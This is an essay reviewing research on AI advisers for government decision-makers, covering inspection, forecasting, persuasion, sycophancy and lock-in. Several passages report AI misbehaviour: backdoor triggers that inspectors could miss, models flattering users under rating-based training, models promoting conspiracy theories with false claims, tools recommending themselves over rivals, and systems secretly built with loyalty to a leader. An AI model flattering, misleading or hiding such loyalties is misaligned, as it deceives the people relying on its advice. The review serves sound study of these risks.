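Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that philosophy matters but that people don't have to solve it in advance. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time and usually carry on. Such errors are existential only if they lead civilisation permanently down the wrong path. He therefore wants AI systems that follow instructions, don't go rogue and strengthen the processes by which people will answer these questions later. When such a system is unsure about a philosophical question,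 it can often ask.

Carlsmith makes an exception for concepts such as manipulation. A highly capable adviser could influence the minister in ways that she doesn't understand and no earlier adviser could have used. To avoid manipulating her, it would have to extend the human concept of manipulation to these new cases in a way that people would endorse. Asking her may not help if the way it asks affects her answer. Dai's worry therefore applies even to an adviser that never gives an opinion on ethics.

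Some people have also proposed ways to make AI good at philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that humans acquired some philosophical knowledge through their general ability to reason, even though evolution didn't select for that knowledge, and that AI might do the same. But he acknowledges that reasoning may only make a system's views more coherent, which doesn't help if the system starts from the wrong intuitions.

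In one of his proposals, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to train better systems. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as a reader can recognise that a great philosopher's work is very good without being able to match it.

This leads to a regress, since each judge is only as trustworthy as the one that trained it. Suppose the human philosophers slightly overrate arguments in a familiar academic style. The first AI judges learn this preference, and the second generation learns to satisfy it. Forethought asks how anyone could ensure that such errors shrink rather than grow. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse also doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Human philosophers could check every generation,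 but the arguments might eventually become too difficult for them.

Bentham's Bulldog finds a proposal by Shulman more promising. Developers would train several systems with different rules for forming beliefs. For example, one system might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories. The developers would test which rules produce the best answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the systems that use those rules philosophical questions.

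This plan avoids the regress because it starts with questions whose answers can be checked against the facts. The difficulty is moving from those questions to ones that can't be checked. A preference for simple theories may work well in physics and badly in ethics, where finding the truth could depend on having the right moral intuitions. Researchers could test part of this step by choosing the rules that work best in physics and seeing whether they also work in history, but they could never test the last part, from history to ethics.

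Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for convergence between different approaches, which would be some evidence that their conclusions are true. This evidence would be much stronger if the systems differed in their training material as well as their rules, because existing models make very similar errors.

For now, no method gives a minister good grounds to let an AI adviser settle a disputed moral question. She can still use one to find objections she has missed or to work out what a principle implies. If the question remains open, she also has reason to prefer a decision her successors can reverse.

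### An adviser that rivals can inspect

The minister might satisfy herself about all of this and still fail to convince anyone else. An opposition party has no reason to accept her private tests, and a rival state has even less. In Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether a good future requires people to agree on philosophical answers or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. For institutions to be enough, rivals will need at least some shared facts to negotiate from.

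Finnveden's idea of having institutions with different political loyalties inspect one adviser is cheaper than Shulman's proposal that each side train its own, and it lets small parties and countries rely on an institution they trust. Shulman's proposal gives each side more control, but Spiro's results suggest that separately developed systems may share many errors. Agreement between American and Chinese advisers would therefore be better evidence that neither government has slanted the answer than that the answer is right.

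Two sides could jointly inspect one adviser. Each side writes 300 test cases and keeps them secret until the test. If the adviser makes no serious errors, each side gets an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of such errors from its own cases and doesn't have to trust the other's. Inspectors from both sides examine the weights and training data, then record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. Each side checks the fingerprint of its own copy, then runs it on its own computers so that its questions don't reveal its plans.

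These steps would prevent a simple substitution and make crude bias easier to find. They would not rule out a hidden trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, which inspectors could miss if they didn't know what to look for. The state that built the model would also have to show its rival a valuable technology. It might agree to share a weaker model, but the rival would then know a better one exists and wonder what advice it gives. For a related reason, Finnveden wanted governments, AI companies and opposition parties to get access to strong advisers at about the same time, so that each could check how the others use theirs.

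The two sides could make the task easier by asking the adviser only factual questions, such as whether a data centre has trained a prohibited model, or whether a foreign company's product matches the one the minister wants to restrict. Inspectors can test an adviser on many questions like these, and people can check some of its answers by other means. Each government would still choose its own policy, so the two sides wouldn't need to agree that the adviser's recommendation is wise.

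## What experiments show about AI advice, flattery and persuasion

An AI adviser could satisfy inspectors from both sides and still do little good, because the minister might ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Researchers study how people use such advice by comparing people with and without an AI system, or one person's answers before and after seeing its recommendation. People mostly give better answers with help, but some do much worse. Nearly all the evidence comes from individuals answering questions that researchers could score.

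### Forecasting with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 experiment in which 991 online participants forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as the dollar's value in roubles. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The comparison group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Errors were 24% smaller in the first group than in the comparison group, and 28% smaller in the second, so the model instructed to reason badly seemed to help as much as the one instructed to reason well.

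One odd question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Without it, the good adviser reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. The study used only six questions, all resolved within six weeks, and no group worked without AI.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says the experiment doesn't isolate why the bad adviser helped. People probably didn't just copy its forecasts. When the researchers asked the badly instructed model directly how many AI papers would appear in December, its answer was more than four times the true number, yet its users' errors on that question were about 30% smaller than the comparison group's. The model may have helped people who had no idea of the right scale. If so, the minister's staff would gain less, because they already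 know the rough size of the usual numbers.

A small pilot study suggests that how people use an AI assistant matters a great deal. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) put 77 adults in Berkeley into teams that discussed questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each person then made their own forecast. Some teams could use one of four AI models, and Ming later sorted their members by how they had worked with it.

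| Forecasters | Number | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| AI models alone | 4 | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Averaged together, the AI users scored about 0.136, barely better than people without AI and much worse than the models alone. Users who sought support for a guess they already had did worse than the 0.25 someone would score by answering 50% to everything. The most accurate users scored higher than the others on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives.

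These figures are only suggestive, because the two most interesting groups had just nine people each. Team members also discussed the questions, so their forecasts were not independent. Ming did not assign the working styles, so good forecasters may simply prefer to argue with a model. Still, the minister has reason to ask her adviser for the best case against her plan before asking whether the plan is good.

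### Following wrong advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. One common remedy is to encourage people to examine the evidence themselves. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested a version of this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answers and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported each answer, and could change their own answers.

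The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The system's wrong answers were most dangerous when a source seemed to support them. Physicians who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with only 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support the wrong answer.

Relying on the sources was usually sensible. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the system's answer, that answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. A reader who learns to follow well-sourced advice will usually benefit, but will also be vulnerable to errors that come with a convincing source. The minister could accept such an error if her adviser cited a news report that only repeated a press release.

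The results also show how hard it is to be a useful check on a good system. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the system was right about 88% of the time, so the physicians would probably have scored slightly higher overall by copying it. But copying would never catch the system's mistakes. To improve on the system, a physician has to accept its answer most of the time and overrule it when it is wrong.

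No group of physicians reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The figures of 15 in 23 and two in 25 come from small samples. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly assign convincing sources to wrong answers, so the cases with such sources may have been harder in other ways.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites similar evidence from less structured work, a randomised trial by Dell'Acqua and co-authors with 758 management consultants. Using AI on tasks beyond its abilities lowered the quality of the consultants' judgement by 19 percentage points, which Dell'Acqua and co-authors attributed to over-reliance. The minister can avoid over-relying on the adviser only if she knows which of her questions are too hard for it.

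### Talking people out of false beliefs

AI advice can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the conversations reduced belief among the 2,190 participants by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

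In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories too new to have years of evidence against them. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, already believed a conspiracy theory about the event. Some discussed it with a language model meant to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and others discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

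The conversations lowered belief by about seven points on a scale from 0 to 100 compared with the unrelated discussion, and by about six compared with the list. The effect is useful but modest, since a person who drops from 65 to 58 still leans toward the theory. After the attack on Trump, when people knew very little about the gunman, the model relied less on facts than it had with older theories and more often advised people to wait for evidence.

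The follow-ups on beliefs about later events had mixed results. Two months after the first attack on Trump, an armed man was found near him. Participants who had talked with the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second incident. But the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later. They did lower general belief in conspiracy theories by about three points, which is weak evidence of a lasting benefit.

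### When persuasion and accuracy separate

An AI system that can argue people out of a false belief might be equally able to argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

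| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, but without the instruction to be accurate, the model was not clearly more persuasive on average when debunking them than when promoting them. Very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against a theory. The instruction reduced the model's ability to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to debunk them, partly because it sometimes refused to promote them or argued against them instead. When it did promote them, it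 could still mislead people by selecting true facts.

When the model corrected its own false claims straight afterwards, belief in the theories fell below its starting level, at least in the short run. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Developers can therefore make a model much less likely to mislead, but in early 2026 only one of these four models showed much resistance.

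*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, compared AI with people who are very good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group discussed a neutral topic with an AI.

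Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100. AI moved them 4.6 points further, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

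AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

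Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a group of conversations was than the number of accurate claims. People also had little sense of when they were hearing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

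This gives the minister a reason to prefer short advice. If her staff need five minutes to check each claim, 37 claims will take them about three hours and 12 will take one hour.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. They had not planned this follow-up. It suggests that a single conversation rarely changes someone's opinion permanently, but the minister has only six weeks and might consult her adviser every day. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would have a cumulative effect. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

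### Flattery and the trouble with user ratings

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 people considered hypothetical disputes. In the second, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

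The sycophantic responses left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but people rated them higher and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments concerned personal quarrels and measured what people intended to do, not what they did. If the effect carries over to politics, a minister who describes her dispute with an AI company to a flattering model may become less willing to accept a reasonable deal.

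This preference matters because developers often train models on users' ratings. Suppose the minister's staff believe that a restriction will stop attackers, but the attackers will just switch to another model. A flattering adviser tells the staff that their plan will work, and an accurate one tells them that it won't. To use invented figures, the staff rate any well-written answer 8 out of 10, then take off 1.5 points if it contradicts them and 4 points if they notice that it is wrong. They notice a wrong answer 20% of the time.

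The flattering answer averages 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, and the correct one averages 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, so training on these ratings teaches the model to flatter. The correct answer would score higher only if the staff noticed the flattering answer's error more than 37.5% of the time. They may well notice that often in simple arithmetic, so the same ratings could make a model better at arithmetic but worse at policy advice.

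The persuasion experiments suggest that people often fail to notice errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. In the first two of four experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, participants rated the arguments of the model that promoted the theory higher than those of the model that argued against it (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5 in the first). In the pooled analysis of all four, however, the model that argued against the theory received better ratings, so people don't always prefer the misleading adviser.

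Low ratings don't prove that a tool is good for people either. Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions and withheld answers, and they rated it about 1 to 2 out of 10. Nine of the 30 reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of the 42 AI users in the main experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who might otherwise have copied an answer did no better than those without AI.

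Developers could also ask people to rate advice again once they know the outcome, although this is slow. Another option is to put the same question to the model as if from users with opposite opinions, and penalise it when its factual answer changes to suit the user.

### Does heavy use weaken people's own judgement?

If officials lose the skill to judge a question themselves, they become less able to notice bad advice. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) suggests that constant praise from AI could make people overconfident and weaken their critical thinking, but this is a conjecture.

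The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and co-authors reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have become less attentive, but the study had no comparison group, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed.

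Ming also measured the brain activity of seven volunteers. Those who adopted the model's answers showed about 43% less of one signal that may reflect mental effort, but researchers dispute what the signal means, and seven people are too few to support a conclusion. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Frequent use may teach people where AI goes wrong, or sceptical people may use it differently. To find out whether analysts lose skill from using AI, a ministry could have them work without it on a few randomly chosen cases each month and track their accuracy.

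### From individuals to institutions

Better individual judgements don't always make a group more accurate. Suppose nine analysts independently estimate what a restriction will cost, and each is typically wrong by $10 million. If their errors are unbiased, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about $3.3 million. Now suppose an AI adviser reduces each analyst's typical error to $8 million but makes their errors correlated at 0.6. By the formula for correlated answers, the nine are now worth about 1.6 independent analysts, and the typical error of their average nearly doubles to $6.4 million.

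*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence of this effect among their forecasters. AI advice can therefore make a crowd less accurate but doesn't always do so, and the risk probably depends on how much people's advice overlaps. The minister could reduce this risk by having analysts write down their own estimates before any of them consults the adviser.

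A more accurate forecast can also fail to help the organisation that uses it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a study of bakeries in which AI support improved forecasts of next-day demand and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. A ministry could similarly act on whatever its adviser forecasts best and neglect a more important goal.

There is much less evidence about public institutions. The physicians, forecasters and survey participants gave their own answers, and none had to persuade a cabinet or defend a choice to voters. The Habermas Machine experiments involved groups, but they measured agreement, not whether the groups' beliefs became more accurate. None of these experiments gave an AI adviser to randomly chosen ministries or policy teams and compared their later decisions with those of the others. A government could start with 40 policy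 teams, give the adviser to a random half, and have each team agree on forecasts of what its own policies will achieve within a year.

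## Whether such tools can be steered toward good use

If a trial like that showed that an AI adviser improves policy, other governments, companies and political parties would want it too, and some of them would have worse aims than the minister's.

### Who gains from a better tool

On one view, better tools only make people more effective at what they were already doing. A government planning an invasion wants accurate forecasts as much as one trying to prevent a war. A company could use an AI negotiator to fix prices with its rivals, and a censor could use fact-checking software to find posts to remove.

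Whether a forecasting tool helps prevent war or start one depends largely on who sees its forecasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and that a war would do damage worth 10 to each. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and won't settle for less. Together they demand 120 when there is only 100 to divide, so they fight. If both trust a forecast that gives them equal chances, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting and will settle for that much, which leaves 20 to bargain over. But if only one state has the tool, it may learn when its rival's defences will be weakest and attack then.

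Other tools, such as a provenance tracer that follows a claim back to its source, favour honest users whoever owns them. When the minister's staff trace a lobbyist's claim, they find the safety test he was quoting if he was honest, and a press release or nothing if he wasn't. A dishonest lobbyist can run the tracer too, but it won't supply the missing test, and forging one is harder than making up a claim. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* treats such tools as inherently favouring defence, partly because provenance is hard to fake, but says that Forethought hasn't explored the question deeply.

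A confidential negotiator, by contrast, helps any group whose members want a deal but fear betrayal. Three AI companies could use one to agree on a safer release schedule, or to raise the price of the advisers they sell to ministries. Price-fixing often collapses because members can profit by cheating. Suppose each company earns $50 million a year by keeping to the secret price, while a company that cheats earns $70 million a year until the others notice and $30 million a year after they retaliate. If nobody can detect cheating, each company is tempted to cheat. If a confidential monitor exposes it after a year, a cheater earns $130 million over three years instead of the $150 million it would have earned by keeping to the price, so the cartel holds.

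The tracer's user can't choose what it finds, whereas the negotiator helps its users with whatever aims they bring. A censor could still use a tracer to find out who first leaked a document, so developers should have it trace claims to documents and not to private individuals. They could also make the negotiator safer by having it send every agreement to a regulator. The companies could still agree on a release schedule, but the regulator would block the price-fixing deal. This wouldn't work for every good agreement, since two states may need to keep theirs secret. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for making commitments binding could lead humanity to lock in some choices before it is wise enough to make them.

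AI persuasion could lead people toward true beliefs or false ones. Finnveden's essay for Forethought proposes comparing how well a system persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. In 2024 he cited a test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of the truth. The later experiments on conspiracy theories found no clear advantage for the truth in GPT-4o unless the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, so developers can't assume that models will be better at persuading people of the truth by default.

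### Could the work speed up AI itself?

Funding work to improve a model's reasoning may advance the capability AI companies want most. If very powerful AI arrives sooner as a result, people will have less time to use the better tools before then.

In its call for forecasting and reasoning projects, Coefficient Giving accepted that the work could produce useful training data or encourage developers to compete on benchmarks. But it thought the net effect was more likely to be positive, because the sums were fairly modest and the projects concerned downstream tasks instead of fundamental improvements to models. It also expected the tools to make models more transparent and better calibrated, and it tried to define the call's scope to avoid rewarding "agentic or deceptive potential".

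The point about modest sums is weaker than it looks. A small programme does little harm, but it also does little good, and what matters is how the two compare. In this invented example, each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe:

| | $10 million | $1 billion, benefits grow in proportion | $1 billion, benefits tail off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that the tools remove | 0.002 points | 0.2 points | 0.06 points |
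| How much sooner powerful AI arrives | 6 hours | 25 days | 25 days |
| Risk that the lost time adds | 0.0008 points | 0.083 points | 0.083 points |
| Overall effect on risk | Falls by 0.0012 points | Falls by 0.117 points | Rises by 0.023 points |

Spending 100 times as much would turn a good programme into a bad one here only if the best projects come first and later ones add less protection but just as much acceleration. That is a realistic worry for a field whose advocates want about 30% of people working on existential risk to join it and AI companies to give it a large share of their computing power.

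At that size, Coefficient's answer would depend on its other arguments, which suit some projects better than others. A fact-tracer uses an existing model to find documents, so it would contribute little to the next model however many people worked on it. But Coefficient wanted automatic question-writing partly for training AI forecasters. It would supply huge numbers of new real-world problems whose answers arrive later, and training on these could plausibly improve a model's general judgement.

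Finnveden gave an example of a scope limit that has a drawback. Past-casting over a century or more would require training a model mostly on synthetic data (text written by other models), so that it learned nothing about later events. He advised against working on how to do this, because it would be very useful for AI capabilities in general, and he expected AI companies to work it out themselves.

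Forethought's appendices to the essay on AI tools suggest that the answer could change later. Forethought argues that going without protective AI applications will do more harm as AI applications come to shape more of the world. Nobody has measured how much any of these projects speeds up AI, but a funder could still ask whether an AI company would gladly buy the data a project produces. If so, the project is more likely to accelerate AI, and it probably doesn't need the funder's money.

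### What AI companies will leave out

Zershaaneh's *AI for societal decision making*, a forum post introducing a guide to the field, lists as a possible pitfall that someone might have built a tool anyway. This already seems true of short-range forecasting tools. Better technology can also make a tool obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Once AI can do most of the development, anyone may be able to copy today's work cheaply.

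The objection is especially strong where an industry is already large. When Vaintrob suggested AI tools for cybersecurity, Moorhouse replied that people worried about existential risk have little influence compared with the existing industry, and that AI companies would pay for their own protection. Vaintrob conceded she didn't know how the companies were doing, but thought governments were clearly underinvesting.

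Companies supply what customers notice and pay for, which leaves several gaps:

| Companies have good reason to supply | They are likely to leave out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that don't invent court cases | Answers that stay the same when a user rephrases the question with a political slant | A lawyer notices a fake case, but a user sees only one version of the answer |
| A pleasant assistant | An adviser that contradicts its user | Mild flattery makes many users more satisfied |
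| Private tests of their own models | Open audits that compare rivals | A bad result loses sales, while the benefit goes to everyone |
| Advisers for banks and large ministries | Advisers for town councils and small opposition parties | These users can't pay much |

Coefficient's call makes the first two points and singles out flattery as a case where market forces consistently push the wrong way. A donor who funds careful measurement of flattery is therefore unlikely to displace work that a company was about to publish. The last two rows follow from ordinary commercial incentives, but there could be exceptions, such as a company with an unusually honest model, which would have reason to welcome an open audit.

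Forethought also suggests showing that a tool is valuable and then letting companies take over. For example, a donor could pay for the first ten town councils to use an AI adviser, publish what it cost and saved, and stop paying if a supplier then offered it to the rest.

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the guide Zershaaneh introduced, calls for a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people to join the field for now, because it isn't mature and the work could do harm. The guide also ranks the problem below 80,000 Hours' top priorities. This caution seems more sensible than rapidly expanding the field to 30% of everyone working on existential risk, given how quickly the market filled one of the field's main gaps.

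### How misplaced trust could last

Trust lock-in can begin without bad intentions. Forethought thinks the most likely case is a mediocre tool that arrives early, gains users, and recommends itself over its rivals because its maker wants to keep those users. A less likely but worse case is a tool that passes as neutral while serving its maker's agenda.

Suppose each of 100 ministries values an AI adviser at its quality plus four times the share of ministries that use it, because shared tools make joint work easier and popularity looks like evidence of reliability. An old adviser with a quality of 5 and 90 users is worth 5 + 3.6 = 8.6. A new one with a quality of 8 and 10 users is worth 8 + 0.4 = 8.4. No ministry on the old adviser gains by switching alone, although all of them would be better off if everyone switched, since the new adviser would be worth 12 if every ministry used it and the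 old one only 9. If published tests made ministries care half as much about popularity, the new adviser would be worth 8.2 and the old one 6.8, so ministries would gain by switching even alone.

In epistemic power concentration, whoever has the best tools makes better investments or wins more political contests, then uses the money or power to stay ahead. *The good, the bad and the ugly* raises the possibility that elites would keep good tools for themselves while everyone else's understanding got worse. This might fail, because the elites' own AI systems would learn from the same polluted information. The evidence of such concentration so far is mixed. A developer who spent about $2,000 beat much richer startups in the Metaculus Cup, but X's own AI writer produces about half of the Community Notes that X shows.

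Dependence makes both problems worse, because officials who have lost the skill to judge advice may not recognise a better adviser. An office could become dependent simply by not replacing experienced analysts who retire.

Societies have recovered from bad information before, but *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives two reasons why recovery might be harder this time. First, distorting what people believe used to require many willing helpers and provoked more opposition the further it went, but AI could replace the helpers. Second, AI may change sources of information much faster than people and institutions can adapt. Flaws could also pass from one generation of tools to the next, since new models are trained partly on text that older ones wrote.

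Waiting for good tools could let a worse one become the standard, although these risks seem to favour waiting. Forethought doubts that early development makes harmful lock-in more likely, since some tool will come first anyway, and adds that the people most worried about lock-in may do harm by staying out of development. This is a good reason for careful developers to start early, but it doesn't justify a ministry relying on a poor tool.

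A ministry can reduce the tension by adopting tools early where mistakes show up quickly and the tools are easy to drop, as in short-range forecasting. For a tool that advises on regulation, the minister could sign a one-year contract, keep her department's records in a format other systems can read, and invite rival bids again before renewing. Her staff would then learn from an early version without committing their successors to it.

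### When leaders don't want the advice

The most discouraging possibility is that leaders already know enough and have reasons to act badly anyway. Finnveden partly agrees, since he thinks people's beliefs are worse than they need to be partly because political and self-serving forces distort them, and that these forces won't go away on their own. One reader of *The good, the bad and the ugly* suggested that most of the task may be getting people to want accurate beliefs. The reader argued that people who feel threatened often look for allies and adopt their allies' beliefs.

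Better information may still help if the right people have it. Suppose restricting the dangerous model would cut the risk of an attack from 20% to 10% but lower the minister's support by 3 points. An attack would lower it by 15 points, or by 40 if voters learned that she had ignored a warning. If the advice stays private, she expects to lose 0.2 × 15 = 3 points by doing nothing and 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.5 by restricting, so she does nothing. A more accurate private forecast wouldn't change her mind. If the advice is public, she expects to lose 0.2 × 40 = 8 points by doing nothing and still 4.5 by restricting, so she restricts.

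A minister who expects unwelcome advice may not ask for it. Parliament could get around this by requiring a public forecast before certain decisions, as many countries require an environmental assessment before a large building project.

*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short forum note, applies similar reasoning to a leader who tries to seize power. It argues that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, such a leader would struggle to win a majority, and public opinion would make courts and legislatures more willing to resist. Congress might vote itself more funding, for example. As evidence that information matters, the note cites the significant role that control of it has played in past coups and in the weakening of democracies. It concedes that a very powerful executive could act before anyone could stop it, or collude with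 powerful companies.

The note took half an hour to write, and its premise is extreme, since no tool will make everyone understand their interests. The note doesn't estimate how much a partial improvement would help. Its historical point also supports the opposite conclusion, because a leader who controls the main AI adviser controls much of what people know.

Vaintrob is more hopeful about ordinary politics. On Forethought's podcast, she said that no party benefits when many of its own voters die in a pandemic, so even partisan AI advisers could greatly improve policy. Her argument is plausible for disasters that hurt everyone, but less helpful when parties disagree about who should bear the burden of preventing them.

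Officials may ignore advice because it doesn't meet their needs, as well as because of bad incentives. According to *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, while forecasters give them precise answers to questions they never asked. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that fitting conditional policy forecasts to decision-makers' needs is one of the field's big challenges. If this is the main problem, officials need help choosing questions before they need better forecasts.

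In the discussion *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, one participant cited examples involving senior decision-makers in the British and American governments and safety teams at AI companies. These examples count against the claim that leaders never want forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts changed what leaders did. A ministry could test why officials ignore forecasts by having them write their own questions. If they still ignored forecasts from a source they trusted, bad incentives would be the more likely cause.

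### Comparing the ways to steer

People who want to steer these tools have proposed four main means, each of which addresses different problems:

| Means | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Open and auditable tools | Bias that inspectors know how to look for | Misuse by someone who copies the tool |
| Public evaluations | Known faults going unnoticed, and trust based only on popularity | Faults that nobody tests for, and developers tuning a model to the test |
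| Choice of builder | Design choices that serve profit or a party | Honest mistakes, or a later change of owner |
| Access rules | Misuse by outsiders, or a monopoly if rivals get access too | Misuse by people who have access |

Forethought wants tools to leave an audit trail that people can use to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. A developer can allow such checks without releasing the tool. Publishing everything about a provenance tracer would do little harm, but for a confidential negotiator it would be safer to let independent inspectors examine the code and model without making either available to a would-be cartel.

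Public evaluations are cheaper. Coefficient hoped they would start a competition, which could influence companies that would never open their models to inspection. Vaintrob suggested measuring how much better informed people are after using a popular system. This avoids the problem of getting people to adopt a new tool, since it puts pressure on the developers of tools they already use.

Evaluations can miss effects that are small but matter when a system has many users. If an AI adviser changed how 1% of ten million voters vote, it would affect 100,000 votes. A trial that compares 1,000 people who use the adviser with 1,000 who don't could reliably detect only a shift of about six percentage points or more. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000 people in each group. Researchers can look for slanted answers much more cheaply by sending a model thousands of automated questions,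 but that doesn't show how the answers affect voters.

It matters who builds a tool because the builder makes decisions that no test covers, such as what the tool optimises and who can afford it. *The good, the bad and the ugly* warns that a company might train a system partly on its own profits without recognising the bias this creates. An AI adviser trained this way might learn to tell customers what they want to hear, because they then renew their contracts. A nonprofit has less reason to train a tool this way, but it may be unable to afford the best models and can also become too attached to its own product.

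Limiting access to a few trusted users would keep out criminals but could create the small, powerful group that people fear. Finnveden's idea of giving rivals access at about the same time would reduce that danger. Rules against outsiders also wouldn't prevent misuse by leaders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, or secretly build such loyalty into systems that others rely on.

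Laws could support all four means. Besides rules on consistency, Finnveden suggests banning companies from paying to have others' AI systems favour them. He is warier of a law against blatant falsehoods, which could be good if judges applied it reasonably but very bad if it were used to push political agendas.

The minister could combine several of these measures by buying the AI adviser from a company with no stake in the model she may restrict, giving the opposition the same version, and publishing the results of tests that neither side designed alone. These measures would all fail if one government owned the company that built the adviser, appointed the auditors and decided who got access. People in that country would then need an adviser from abroad to check the advice they got from their own.
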